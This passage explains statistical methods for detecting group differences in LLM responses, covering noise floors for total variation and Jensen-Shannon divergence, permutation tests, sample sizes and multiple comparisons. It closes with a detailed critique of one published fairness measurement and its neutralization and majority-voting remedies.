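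The results ranged from 0.28, for GPT-4's university advice in English, to 0.60, for Sonnet's relocation advice in Chinese. In English, GPT-4 had the lowest divergence of the three models on every task. Averaged over languages, GPT-4 did best on universities and travel but worst on relocation, where it scored 0.40 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.37.

These numbers are hard to interpret because each language is part of the pool it is compared with. If the six languages contribute equally, even a language that shared no scores with the others would have a JSD of only 0.65 bits. Liu and colleagues don't state their units. If Sonnet's 0.60 for Chinese is in bits, its scores in Chinese barely overlapped with its scores in the other languages, which seems unlikely on a ten-point scale. The figures may be square roots of JSD.

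Readers also can't tell from the numbers whom the differences favour, because the numbers pool the scores of all the options. GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 10 points in Chinese and 7 in English. If it had also given an American university 7 points in Chinese and 10 in English, the two differences would have cancelled out in the pooled scores. A model that added a point to every score in French would have a high divergence without favouring France.

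Liu and colleagues found that models tended to rate a country's options higher in that country's language, but this favouritism appeared only when they subtracted each language's average score and looked at countries separately. For GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, the advantage was 0.52 points for China and 0.01 for the United States.

Comparing a group with a pool that includes it also makes large groups look normal. If a group makes up a share *s* of the pool, its TV from the pool is (1 − *s*) times its TV from everybody else. Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another, with a TV of 0.50 between them. The majority is then 0.05 from the pool and the minority 0.45, even though each group is 0.50 from the other. Comparing each group with everybody outside it removes this effect.

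### Small and intersectional groups

Groups defined by a single attribute are themselves pools, so differences can cancel inside them. The refusals in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* are a striking case. With explicitly stated groups, Claude's refusal rates were:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Asian | 96% | 0% | 48% |
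| Both | 48% | 50% | 49% |

Comparing Black with Asian people gives a TV of 0.02, and so does comparing women with men. Yet Claude described every Black woman and refused to describe any Black man. Each of the four combinations of ethnicity and gender has 25 replies to a single prompt, so the pattern may be specific to these four prompts. It is still a real difference in the replies, and comparisons by ethnicity or gender alone would not show it.

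Crossing two genders, four ethnicities and five generations produces 40 subgroups and 780 pairs. In logs of real use, most of these subgroups will be tiny. A subgroup that makes up 1% of users supplies about 20 of 2,000 prompts, and if the evaluator splits those among 50 tasks, many tasks will have none. Such a subgroup has little effect on an average weighted by number of users, since a TV of 0.50 from everyone else adds only 0.005. An unweighted maximum can give it too much influence, because a group with 20 replies can easily look the most divergent by chance.

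An evaluator who writes the prompts can avoid both problems by collecting the same number of responses for every subgroup, however rare it is among real users. With 40 subgroups, 50 tasks and 100 responses per task for each subgroup, this requires 200,000 responses. If that is too many, cutting tasks is usually better than merging subgroups, because the remaining comparisons still show which subgroup received which responses.

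## Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose a chatbot recommends a lawyer half the time, regardless of who asks, and an evaluator collects two replies for each of two groups. This is like tossing four coins, which has 16 equally likely outcomes. The groups get the same number of recommendations in six of them, differ by one in eight, and differ by two in the other two. The measured total variation distance (TV) is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1, and it averages 0.375 even though the true distance is zero.

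Larger samples reduce this error but don't remove it. TV rises whether chance makes a share too high or too low, so the errors never cancel. JSD has the same problem because it can't be negative. The noise floor is the average divergence that random sampling alone produces when a model treats two groups identically.

### Calculating the noise floor

Suppose each group gets *n* independent replies, sorted into *k* categories, and a category has the same true probability *p* for both groups. The difference between the two sample shares, p̂ − q̂, averages zero and has a variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If it is roughly normally distributed, its average absolute size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up the categories and halving gives

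average TV ≈ Σ √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (π*n*) )

For JSD, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, a study of credit risk models, derive an approximation for two samples from the same distribution:

JSD in nats ≈ ⅛ Σ (p̂ − q̂)² / *p*

The average of (p̂ − q̂)² is the variance given above, so each term of the sum averages 2(1 − *p*)/*n*. The *k* terms add up to 2(*k* − 1)/*n*, and dividing by 8 gives

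average JSD ≈ (*k* − 1) / (4*n*) nats

They also show that 4*n* times the JSD in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. An evaluator can look up this standard distribution to find how large a JSD chance produces one time in twenty. For four equally common categories, the results are:

| Replies per group | Average TV | Average JSD (bits) | JSD that chance exceeds 5% of the time (bits) |
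|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

With 100 replies per group, an evaluator should expect a TV of 0.10 even from a model that treats the groups identically. Collecting ten times as many replies reduces the values expected by chance, to a tenth for JSD but only to about a third for TV.

The floor for JSD rises with the number of categories, which is another reason not to use too many clusters. With 100 replies per group, it is 0.069 bits for 20 categories, six times as high as for four. The floor for TV also depends on how common the categories are. With four categories and 50 replies per group, it is 0.14 if the categories are equally common, but 0.08 if one has 85% of the replies and the others have 5% each.

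When the groups differ in size, replacing 1/(4*n*) with ⅛(1/*m* + 1/*n*) gives the floor for JSD with samples of *m* and *n* replies. The smaller group affects this floor most. However many replies the larger group has, the floor stays at least half as high as it would be if both groups were the size of the smaller one.

These formulas are rough for very small samples. In the example with two replies per group, the formula for TV gives 0.40, close to the exact 0.375, but the formula for JSD gives 0.18 bits when the exact average is 0.28. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected replies in every category, preferably ten, and at least 400 per group. Below that, they suggest merging categories or using a permutation test.

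Ignoring the noise floor can change a study's conclusion. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured how easily an observer could guess a US congressperson's party from their words. Speakers can choose from so many phrases that one party uses many of them more often by chance. Without correcting for this, speech appears no more partisan now than in the past. With the correction, the chance of guessing correctly from a one-minute speech rose only from 54% in 1873–75 to 57% in 1989–90, then reached 73% by 2007–09.

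Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero doesn't reliably prevent its answers from varying between runs. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, it eliminated this variation for three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but a model they reached through a commercial service still gave different answers between runs in 22 of 960 comparisons. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the evaluator measures. If a model answers yes to 51% of one group and 49% of another, always picking the likelier answer turns a TV of 0.02 into a TV of 1. If the shares are 60% and 90%, it turns a TV of 0.30 into zero.

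### The permutation test

A permutation test finds the noise floor from the replies, without assuming a normal distribution. For a task-by-task divergence between two groups, the test works as follows.

1. Calculate D(*t*) for each task and average the results over the tasks.
2. Within each task, put both groups' replies in one pile, shuffle it and deal out two new groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the average divergence again from the shuffled groups.
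4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Count the shuffles whose average is at least as large as the real one. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

If the model treats the groups identically, the group labels are arbitrary, and the real labeling is equivalent to a random shuffle. A small p-value means that shuffling rarely produces a divergence as large as the observed one. The mean of the shuffled averages is the noise floor for this set of replies, which is the divergence expected from chance alone.

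The added one stands for the real arrangement. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that most published permutation p-values are calculated without it, which makes them too low by about one divided by the number of shuffles. Some software even gives a p-value of exactly zero.

For a very small sample, the evaluator can check every way of dividing the replies into two groups. The six replies in the earlier cough example (two urgent, two conditional and two home remedies) gave a TV of 0.67. There are 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three, and 12 of them give the same TV, so the p-value is 0.60 and the difference could easily be due to chance, even though it looks large.

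The evaluator has to shuffle the group labels within each task because the groups may have asked different things. If women asked most of the questions about contraception, shuffling across tasks would spread the replies to those questions evenly between the groups. The real groups would then differ more than the shuffled ones, even if the model had answered everyone alike. If the evaluator used the group labels to choose the categories, they have to choose the categories again, in the same way, after each shuffle.

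In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) apply a permutation test to free text without sorting it into categories. They collect replies to an original prompt and to a changed one, and use embeddings to measure how similar each pair of replies is. They then calculate JSD between two sets of similarities: those among replies to the original prompt, and those between replies to the two prompts. The test shuffles the replies and recalculates every similarity. Shuffling the similarities themselves would be wrong because they are correlated, since each reply contributes to many of them.

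One experiment compared responses to a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". For GPT-4, JSD was between 0.20 and 0.25 for four medical roles, none of them statistically significant, and 0.32 for a comedian (p < 0.001). Chance could easily have produced a JSD of 0.25 in this experiment, though a reader who saw only that number would probably take it for a substantial change.

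### What counts as one observation

The test above shows whether a model responds differently to these particular prompts. Evaluators usually want to draw a conclusion about a group, and for that purpose a thousand replies to one prompt are not a thousand independent observations. If a chatbot gives different advice to Lakisha and Emily, collecting more replies will make that finding more certain, but it can't show whether the chatbot would also treat Tamika and Allison differently.

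Suppose a chatbot tells an average of 50% of users in each group to see a doctor, but the rate varies from name to name with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An evaluator collects 200 replies for each of five names per group. Treating all 1,000 replies per group as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference between the groups. The real standard error is 6.7 points, because each group has only five names. A test at the 5% level that uses the 2.2-point figure would find a significant difference about half the time, even though the groups have the same average rate. With 50 names per group and 20 replies for each name, the same number of replies would give a real standard error of 3.0 points.

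To allow for this, the evaluator should shuffle whole names between the groups, so that all the replies for Lakisha, across every task, move together. Each real user's prompts should also stay together. If the evaluator places the same earlier conversation before several requests, the replies to those requests should move together too.

In a permutation test that shuffles names between groups, the number of names limits how small the p-value can be. There are 252 ways to assign ten names to two groups of five. Swapping the two groups leaves the divergence unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With three names per group, it is 2/20, or 0.10, so no result could be significant at the 5% level, however much the replies differ.

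If the conclusion should extend to new tasks, the test needs to treat tasks as the units. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) does this for prompts with and without a language learner's mistakes. In each of 10,000 rounds, it swaps the two versions of each item with a probability of one half and recalculates the mean difference. This works for signed differences, such as the change in the share of replies that recommend a doctor, but not for an average of task-by-task TV or JSD, because swapping the two groups within a task doesn't change D(*t*).

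A test of this kind needs at least six tasks to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Swapping the versions of five tasks gives 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), which compared models' pain scores for patients of different backgrounds, had fewer than six pairs for four of its seven models. One of the four showed an apparent gap of one point, but from only two pairs. Young and Matthews had six cases in their first set, so their smallest possible p-value was 2/64, or 0.03, which was too large to stay significant after correction for the seven comparisons they made with each reference patient. They therefore relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

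A small number of cases can also give a misleading noise floor. In an early test with only four cases, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that identical runs disagreed 13.6% of the time, and two of the six actions seemed never to change. With sixteen cases, the disagreement rate fell to 8.7%. That figure comes from 4,320 comparisons, but they calculated its confidence interval, 5.6% to 11.7%, by resampling the sixteen cases.

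Almost any change to a prompt can alter the reply, so replies can differ for reasons other than random sampling or the user's group. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) therefore compares each name change with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. If a name change alters no more decisions than the random substitutions do, it is weak evidence that the model is reacting to the group.

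### FiSCo: comparing similarity within and between groups

Xu and colleagues at Amazon developed FiSCo (Fine-grained Semantic Comparison), a test for long replies. It measures whether replies to different groups are less similar to each other than replies to the same group.

The evaluator writes *k* versions of a request for each group, which differ only in the user's name or age, and collects one reply to each. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, breaks each reply into claims, such as "set aside specific days for volunteering". For every pair of replies, it compares each claim in either reply with the full text of the other, which may support the claim (entailment), contradict it or do neither. The similarity of two replies is the share of their combined claims that the other reply supports. By default, a contradiction counts the same as a claim that the other reply doesn't mention.

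This gives *k*² similarities between the groups and *k*(*k* − 1) within them. FiSCo compares the two averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of scores to have different variances. FiSCo classifies the prompt as biased if the p-value is below 0.05.

Xu and colleagues first tested the similarity score alone. For each of 383 sets of three replies, people judged which of two replies was closer in meaning to the third. The score matched their judgments 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best of the alternatives, which included embedding methods.

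FiSCo was then tested on whether it can tell groups apart. For each of 82 questions, GPT-4o wrote two sets of ten replies for one invented person and a third set for a different person. Each method had to decide which sets were for the same person. FiSCo was right 70% of the time, and the next best method, which measures word overlap, was right 67% of the time. A method based on toxicity gave nearly every reply a score of zero and was right 51% of the time, so guessing would probably be right about half the time.

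The advantage over counting words is small, and the constructed groups don't represent bias very well. In the career-planning example, the woman is a recent graduate with excellent grades and the man is middle-aged with more than ten years of relevant experience, so good advice for them should differ. The experiment therefore shows how well FiSCo detects a difference in content, but not whether it can detect the effect of gender alone.

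Finally, they applied FiSCo to nine models, all now old. The table gives the share of prompts for which it found a significant difference.

| Model | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 13% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 28% | 37% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15% | 26% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 14% | 15% |
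| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 5% | 10% |

A test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of prompts even when a model treats everyone alike, so Claude 3 Sonnet's result for gender is no evidence of bias. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less biased, but the larger Llama model has higher percentages of flagged prompts than the smaller one for age and race. These percentages don't measure how large the differences are, and they also depend on the number of replies, because a larger sample would make smaller differences significant.

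Another weakness of the p-values is that Welch's test assumes independent scores, and FiSCo's scores are not independent. With ten replies per group, FiSCo calculates 190 similarities from 20 replies. Each reply is used in 19 of them, so one unusual reply lowers many scores at once.

Suppose there are only two kinds of reply, and two replies have a similarity of 1 if they are the same kind and 0 if they aren't. With ten replies per group, the test finds a significant difference whenever the groups' counts of either kind differ by five or more. If both kinds are equally common in both groups, this happens by chance in 4.1% of samples. If one kind makes up 90% of the replies in both groups, it happens in only about 0.1%, so the test is too cautious and could miss real differences. The error could be different with other similarity scores.

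Shuffling the 20 replies between the groups and recalculating the difference in average similarity avoids the problem. Shuffling changes only which of the 190 similarities count as "within" and which count as "between", so it requires no further calls to a language model.

### Correcting the estimate and giving an interval

Even when a measured divergence is statistically significant, it overestimates the true divergence on average. The simplest correction is to subtract the noise floor. If the measured JSD is 0.030 bits with four categories and 50 replies per group, subtracting the noise floor of 0.022 bits leaves 0.008 bits. The evaluator should keep negative results when averaging over tasks, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the overestimate.

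Subtracting the chance floor, which is the average score when the groups don't differ, works best for small differences measured with Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). With total variation distance (TV), it soon removes too much as the true difference grows. Suppose a model says yes to 30% of one group and 70% of another, with 100 replies sampled from each. The second group's sample rate will almost always be higher, so chance errors in the two directions cancel and TV averages 0.40, the correct value. Subtracting the floor of about 0.05 would lower that average to about 0.35.

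The evaluator can also use the bootstrap, drawing new samples with replacement from the observed replies and measuring how much the divergence rises on average. That rise estimates the original error. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) uses this correction for JSD.

The bootstrap is less reliable for confidence intervals. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 100 groups of 50 people for whom a model was equally accurate, and measured the variance in accuracy between the groups. The true variance was zero, but none of 1,000 ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained it. Subtracting the expected sampling error once didn't help, because each bootstrap sample contains that error twice, from the original sample and from the resampling. When they subtracted both, 99.7% of the intervals contained the true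 value.

TV and JSD have the same difficulty near zero. An interval is easier to give for the signed difference in each category's share, which can be positive or negative. If a chatbot recommends a lawyer to 50 of 100 users in one group and 60 of 100 in another, TV is 0.10. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +24 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a large one. When each name has several replies, the evaluator should calculate this interval by resampling whole names.

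### How many replies to collect

For one category with true shares *p* and *q*, the number of independent replies per group that gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about

*n* = 7.85 × ( *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) ) / (*p* − *q*)²

| Shares | Replies per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many replies. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) gives a related rule in terms of JSD. Suppose someone knows both groups' reply distributions and receives a set of replies that all went to one group. They can identify the group with an error rate of at most 5% if the number of replies is at least 3.0 divided by the JSD in nats. For shares of 50% and 60%, that is about 590 replies. This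 number is always enough to identify the group, and often more than necessary, but a real evaluator has a harder task because they must also estimate the distributions.

If replies vary by name or by task, adding names or tasks helps more than adding replies. A pilot study with a few replies for each of many names shows how much of the variation is between names. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities directly avoids random variation between replies, but still needs many names and tasks.

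After the study, the evaluator should report the smallest difference it could reliably have detected. Young and Matthews calculate this as 2.80 times the standard error, which corresponds to the same 80% chance of detection. In their first study, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so the lack of a significant difference there is only weak evidence that no difference exists.

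### Many comparisons, and the largest of them

Comparing four groups pairwise on 50 tasks gives 300 comparisons, and about 15 of them will be significant at the 5% level even if the model treats everyone alike. The simplest way to guard against these false positives is to choose one main test in advance, such as the average divergence over all tasks, and to use the individual comparisons to find out where a difference comes from.

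To draw conclusions from individual comparisons, the evaluator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 300 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.00017. A permutation test needs at least 5,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) tested 42 combinations of model and demographic attribute with 10,000 shuffles each, enough for its corrected threshold of about 0.001.

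Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes it strict when there are hundreds of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. For example, the tenth lowest of 300 must be at most 0.0017. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value that passes and reports the difference for that test and for every test with a smaller p-value. Young and Matthews applied this method to all 1,386 of their comparisons. Without a correction, chance alone would be expected to produce about 69 p-values below 0.05.

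Reporting only the largest difference raises the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose a chatbot says yes to half of the users in every group, and the evaluator collects 50 replies per group. The largest TV between any two groups is then, on average:

| Number of groups | Largest TV, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.31 |

An evaluator who compares two genders and then 40 combinations of gender, ethnicity and generation could therefore conclude that intersectional bias is much worse, even when there is no bias. Lum and colleagues found this upward error in every summary of group differences they examined, including the gap between the highest and lowest group and the average distance from the mean. The error grew when they divided the same 5,000 people into more groups.

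The evaluator can account for this by shuffling the replies, or the names, among all the groups at once and recording the largest divergence from each shuffle. If the real maximum is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the evaluator doesn't need to correct further for the number of pairs. The real maximum will still overstate that pair's true divergence, because the evaluator picked the pair for its large divergence. Collecting new replies for that pair alone gives a fairer estimate.

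### Detectable and important differences

A gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant with 100,000 independent replies per group, while a gap of 15 points usually isn't with only 50. Because significance depends on the number of replies as well as on the model, the evaluator should decide before collecting data how large a difference would matter to users.

An equivalence test can show that a difference is small, which a non-significant result can't do. The evaluator sets a margin based on how large a difference would matter for their purpose, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the signed difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the evaluator can treat the groups as equivalent for that purpose. Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point on the 0–10 pain scale, which is half the change that doctors consider important for a patient. For opioid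 decisions, they chose 10 percentage points. Every difference in pain ratings was within one point, and on the larger set of cases, 237 of 238 were within a quarter of a point.

They also compared differences between patients with differences between models. The same White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The hospital's choice of model could matter far more to a patient in pain than any effect of race or sex that the study might have missed.

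## A published measurement checked step by step

Zhong and colleagues tested their definitions on two sets of prompts, one with an answer key and one without. They conclude that responses to Black women vary the most, and that two simple remedies make the groups' responses more alike. Their paper gives enough prompts and figures to check most of the measurement and to estimate a sample size that it doesn't report.

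### The two experiments

The experiment without an answer key uses BOLD (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), a set of 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia.

1. LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta chat model from 2023, rewrites each opening five times for each of four groups of users: White women, White men, Black women and Black men.
2. OpenThinker, a model with 7 billion parameters, responds to each rewritten prompt.
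3. Zhong and colleagues sort all four groups' responses into four clusters, using the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 and k-means.
4. They calculate JSD between the cluster shares of each pair of groups.

They then repeat the measurement with "neutralized" prompts, which should contain no sign of the user's group.

The other experiment uses Adult, a set of census records that researchers often use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Zhong and colleagues turn each record into a written question, and LLaMA rewrites the question as if a member of one of the four groups were asking about somebody else. OpenThinker then predicts the income. The remedy here is majority voting, which takes the most common answer to several versions of a question.

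"Sensitivity" in the table is Zhong and colleagues' measure of how much responses vary within a group.

| | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, BOLD | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Sensitivity, Adult | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy, Adult | 70% | 70% | 60% | 75% |

On BOLD, the largest divergence between two groups fell from 0.28 to 0.22 after mitigation. Most values were between 0.14 and 0.22 before mitigation, and many were 0.17 or lower after it. On Adult, the largest divergence fell from 0.16 to about 0.09.

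The two sets of divergences are not comparable, because the Adult figures are symmetric KL divergences. If a model outputs yes for 50% of one group and 70% of another, the KL divergences in the two directions add up to 0.17 nats, but the JSD is only 0.02 nats.

### Prompts that name groups

Dhamala and colleagues built BOLD to measure how models describe people, not how they treat users. Most of its prompts name a person, a profession, a religion or an ideology, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able". The model completes the sentence, and the evaluator scores the result for qualities such as sentiment and toxicity. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that BOLD covers only English and may inherit Wikipedia's biases.

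An evaluator can still use these openings to compare users if every group gets the same ones, because the person described then stays the same while the supposed writer changes. But half a sentence isn't a request, and it is hard to say how a Black woman would phrase it differently from a White man. LLaMA might finish the sentence for one group and turn it into a question for another, which would give the groups different tasks. Zhong and colleagues' two worked examples of rewriting both come from the income experiment, so they don't show whether this happened.

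### A rewritten question without its facts

Those two examples start from the same question, about a married, self-employed manager aged 52 who finished high school and works 45 hours a week. The version written as if by a White man is formal and keeps all these facts, and OpenThinker correctly predicts an income above $50,000. The version written as if by a Black woman begins "Hey girl" and uses the words "edumacation" and "boo", and OpenThinker answers it incorrectly.

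Zhong and colleagues present the pair as evidence that style alone changes the prediction, but the second version leaves out the man's age, job, working hours, education and marital status. OpenThinker also receives, after the question, the text of a LLaMA refusal objecting to stereotyped language. OpenThinker's prediction of $50,000 or less is wrong for this man but reasonable for an unknown person, since most people in the dataset earn that little.

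One faulty rewrite doesn't show how common the problem is. But if LLaMA often refused to write as a Black woman, that could explain part of the high sensitivity for this group, because some of the group's prompts would contain the facts and others wouldn't. Zhong and colleagues removed empty or trivial responses, but they don't mention a similar check on the rewritten prompts. Reading 50 rewrites from each group would have shown how many were usable.

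Repeating the rewriting is another useful check. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) generated its prompt variations three times with different random seeds. The estimated bias had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points across seeds and never changed direction. Zhong and colleagues repeated the clustering with five seeds, but this can't show whether another batch of rewrites would have given a different result.

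### The model and the embedding

OpenThinker is an unusual choice for this experiment because it is a small model trained mainly for mathematics, code and science. According to Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, its makers trained the first 7-billion-parameter version on 114,000 questions, 89,000 of them about mathematics. The second version was trained on about a million examples and solved 60.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 29.3% for the first. Zhong and colleagues name the first version in their description of the BOLD experiment but the second version above its results. Either way, the results may not hold for a general-purpose chatbot.

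OpenThinker also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Zhong and colleagues don't say whether they removed that reasoning before embedding the responses. In the forum thread *max model size / max seq length*, Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers confirms that all-mpnet-base-v2 uses only the first 384 word pieces of a text by default, or roughly 300 words. If the reasoning was embedded along with the answer, some clusters may reflect only how the reasoning began.

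### What sensitivity measures

Zhong and colleagues define sensitivity as the entropy of the response once the prompt is fixed, H(Y | X, *t*, *g*), but they describe it as the variability that a group's different phrasings cause. These are different quantities, and they add up to the total:

H(Y | *t*, *g*) = H(Y | X, *t*, *g*) + I(X; Y | *t*, *g*)

The last term is the mutual information between prompt and response, which measures how much the wording affects the response. Suppose a prompt has two equally common phrasings, and a model always outputs "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The total entropy is 1 bit, all of it due to the wording, so sensitivity as Zhong and colleagues define it is zero.

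*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensitivity to phrasing from "output uncertainty", the entropy for a fixed prompt. To measure sensitivity, the paper requests the same classification in 30 phrasings, averages the resulting distributions over the possible answers, and divides the entropy of this average by its maximum. The result is between 0 and 1 and requires no answer key. Measuring output uncertainty from sampled text requires several responses to exactly the same prompt. Five rewrites with one response each give only a rough estimate of the entropy of the averaged distribution.

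### Working out the sample size

The paper doesn't report how many BOLD openings the experiment used, which logarithm base it used for JSD, or how large a divergence to expect by chance. The number of openings matters most. With four clusters, the noise-floor formula gives 0.15 nats for five responses per group, but 0.0075 nats for 20 openings and 100 responses per group. A divergence of 0.28 would be unremarkable in the first case and very strong evidence of a difference in the second.

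The published sensitivities suggest the first case. Five responses can be split among four clusters in only six patterns of counts, and each pattern has a fixed entropy.

| Responses per cluster | Entropy divided by its maximum |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.36 |
| 3, 2 | 0.49 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.69 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.76 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.96 |

The sensitivities for BOLD are 0.36, 0.49, 0.69 and 0.36, all of which appear in this table. Four averages over many openings would be very unlikely to all match values in the table.

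The same patterns also reproduce the published divergences if JSD is in nats. Suppose two groups share only their largest cluster. JSD is 0.28 if one group's responses split 3–2 and the other's split 3–1–1, 0.22 if they split 4–1 and 3–1–1, and 0.14 if both split 4–1. Zhong and colleagues report a maximum of 0.28 and a typical range of 0.14 to 0.22, so the BOLD results probably describe five responses per group to a single opening.

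If so, they are weak evidence of any difference. Moving one response to a new cluster turns a 4–1 split into a 3–1–1 split, so the gap in sensitivity between Black women (0.69) and Black men (0.36) could come from one response.

The divergences are just as uncertain. The formula is only approximate for samples this small. The exact average divergence expected by chance is 0.20 nats if the four clusters are equally common, and 0.14 nats if one has 70% of the responses and the others have 10% each. If the largest divergence comes from a 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split with the same main cluster, a permutation test gives a p-value of 0.44, because 112 of the 252 ways to divide the ten responses into two groups of five produce a JSD at least as high. Correcting for the fact that this is the largest of six pairs would raise the p-value further.

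The income experiment also seems small. All four accuracies are multiples of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 questions. Black women would then have 12 correct answers and Black men 15. Even if the two groups' answers differed on only those three questions, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25.

The paper also has smaller mistakes. For BOLD, Zhong and colleagues write that Black women have the lowest accuracy, but BOLD has no correct answers to measure accuracy against. The same sentence appears in their discussion of Adult, so they probably copied it by accident. In a caption, they also name Black women and Black men as the most different pair on BOLD, but in the text they stress the differences between Black women and both White groups. The reconstructed splits fit the text better.

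### What the study contributes

Five responses can't show whether OpenThinker treats the groups alike, so the experiment is better as a demonstration of a method than as evidence about the model.

The method has several strengths. Zhong and colleagues separate the task from its wording, and variation within a group from differences between groups. In the income experiment, they vary the person who asks and try to keep the person described the same. They also print the prompts needed to find the missing facts.

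### Neutralization

Zhong and colleagues describe neutralization in three ways. One is to remove signs of the user's group from prompts that LLaMA has already written in that group's voice. Another is to mask the groups a prompt mentions, so "Jewish physicist" becomes "physicist". The third, in the appendix, is to instruct LLaMA to rewrite the prompt as "another person" would, rather than as a Black woman would, without implying any gender, race or ethnicity.

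In the third version, LLaMA gets the same instruction for all four groups, so the prompts labelled "Black women" and "White men" are separate batches from the same source. If both batches start from the same openings, the true divergence between them is zero, however biased the answering model is. A fall in D therefore follows from the design of the experiment. It can't show that neutralization would help real users, whom a chatbot company can't instruct to write like somebody else.

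The neutralized results are still useful as a baseline for chance, although they weren't intended as one. If the true divergence is zero, random variation produced the 0.22, and the original 0.28 is only slightly higher. With the splits above, moving one response changes the divergence from 0.28 to 0.22. However, if the groups had different openings, those could account for part of the 0.22.

The first version would be a real remedy, because a chatbot could rewrite every message before the model sees it. To test it, the evaluator should send each prompt in its group's own wording, with and without neutralization, and compare the divergence in each condition with a permutation baseline. The evaluator should also check that neutralization doesn't change the request.

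Hiding group membership from a model can remove information that the task needs. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how American voters had voted from their survey profiles. They measured the error for each group as the gap between its predicted and reported Democratic vote share. Removing race from the profiles for the 2020 election raised the average error across racial groups by about 40% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's predicted Democratic share for Black voters went from within one point of the reported share to 18.5 points below it. Removing gender instead cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama.

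Predicting votes differs from answering users, and it has a known answer. But the contrast between race and gender shows that hiding an attribute can make a model's output either more or less fair. Without an answer key, an evaluator who sees only that D has fallen can't tell which happened.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, a system paraphrases a prompt several times, answers each version and returns the most common answer. This usually makes answers within a group more stable, but it can widen the gap between groups.

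Suppose each answer is independent and is yes with probability *p*. The majority of five answers is yes with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The effect on the gap depends on where the groups start.

| Yes answers without voting | TV | Yes answers after five votes | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 68% and 32% | 0.37 |
| 90% and 70% | 0.20 | 99% and 84% | 0.15 |

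The slope of the formula is 30*p*²(1 − *p*)², which is greater than 1 when *p* is between about 24% and 76%. If both groups are in that range, voting widens the gap between them. As the number of votes increases, each group's answers approach 100% yes or 100% no, so the gap shrinks toward zero if both groups start on the same side of 50% and grows toward 100 points if they start on opposite sides.

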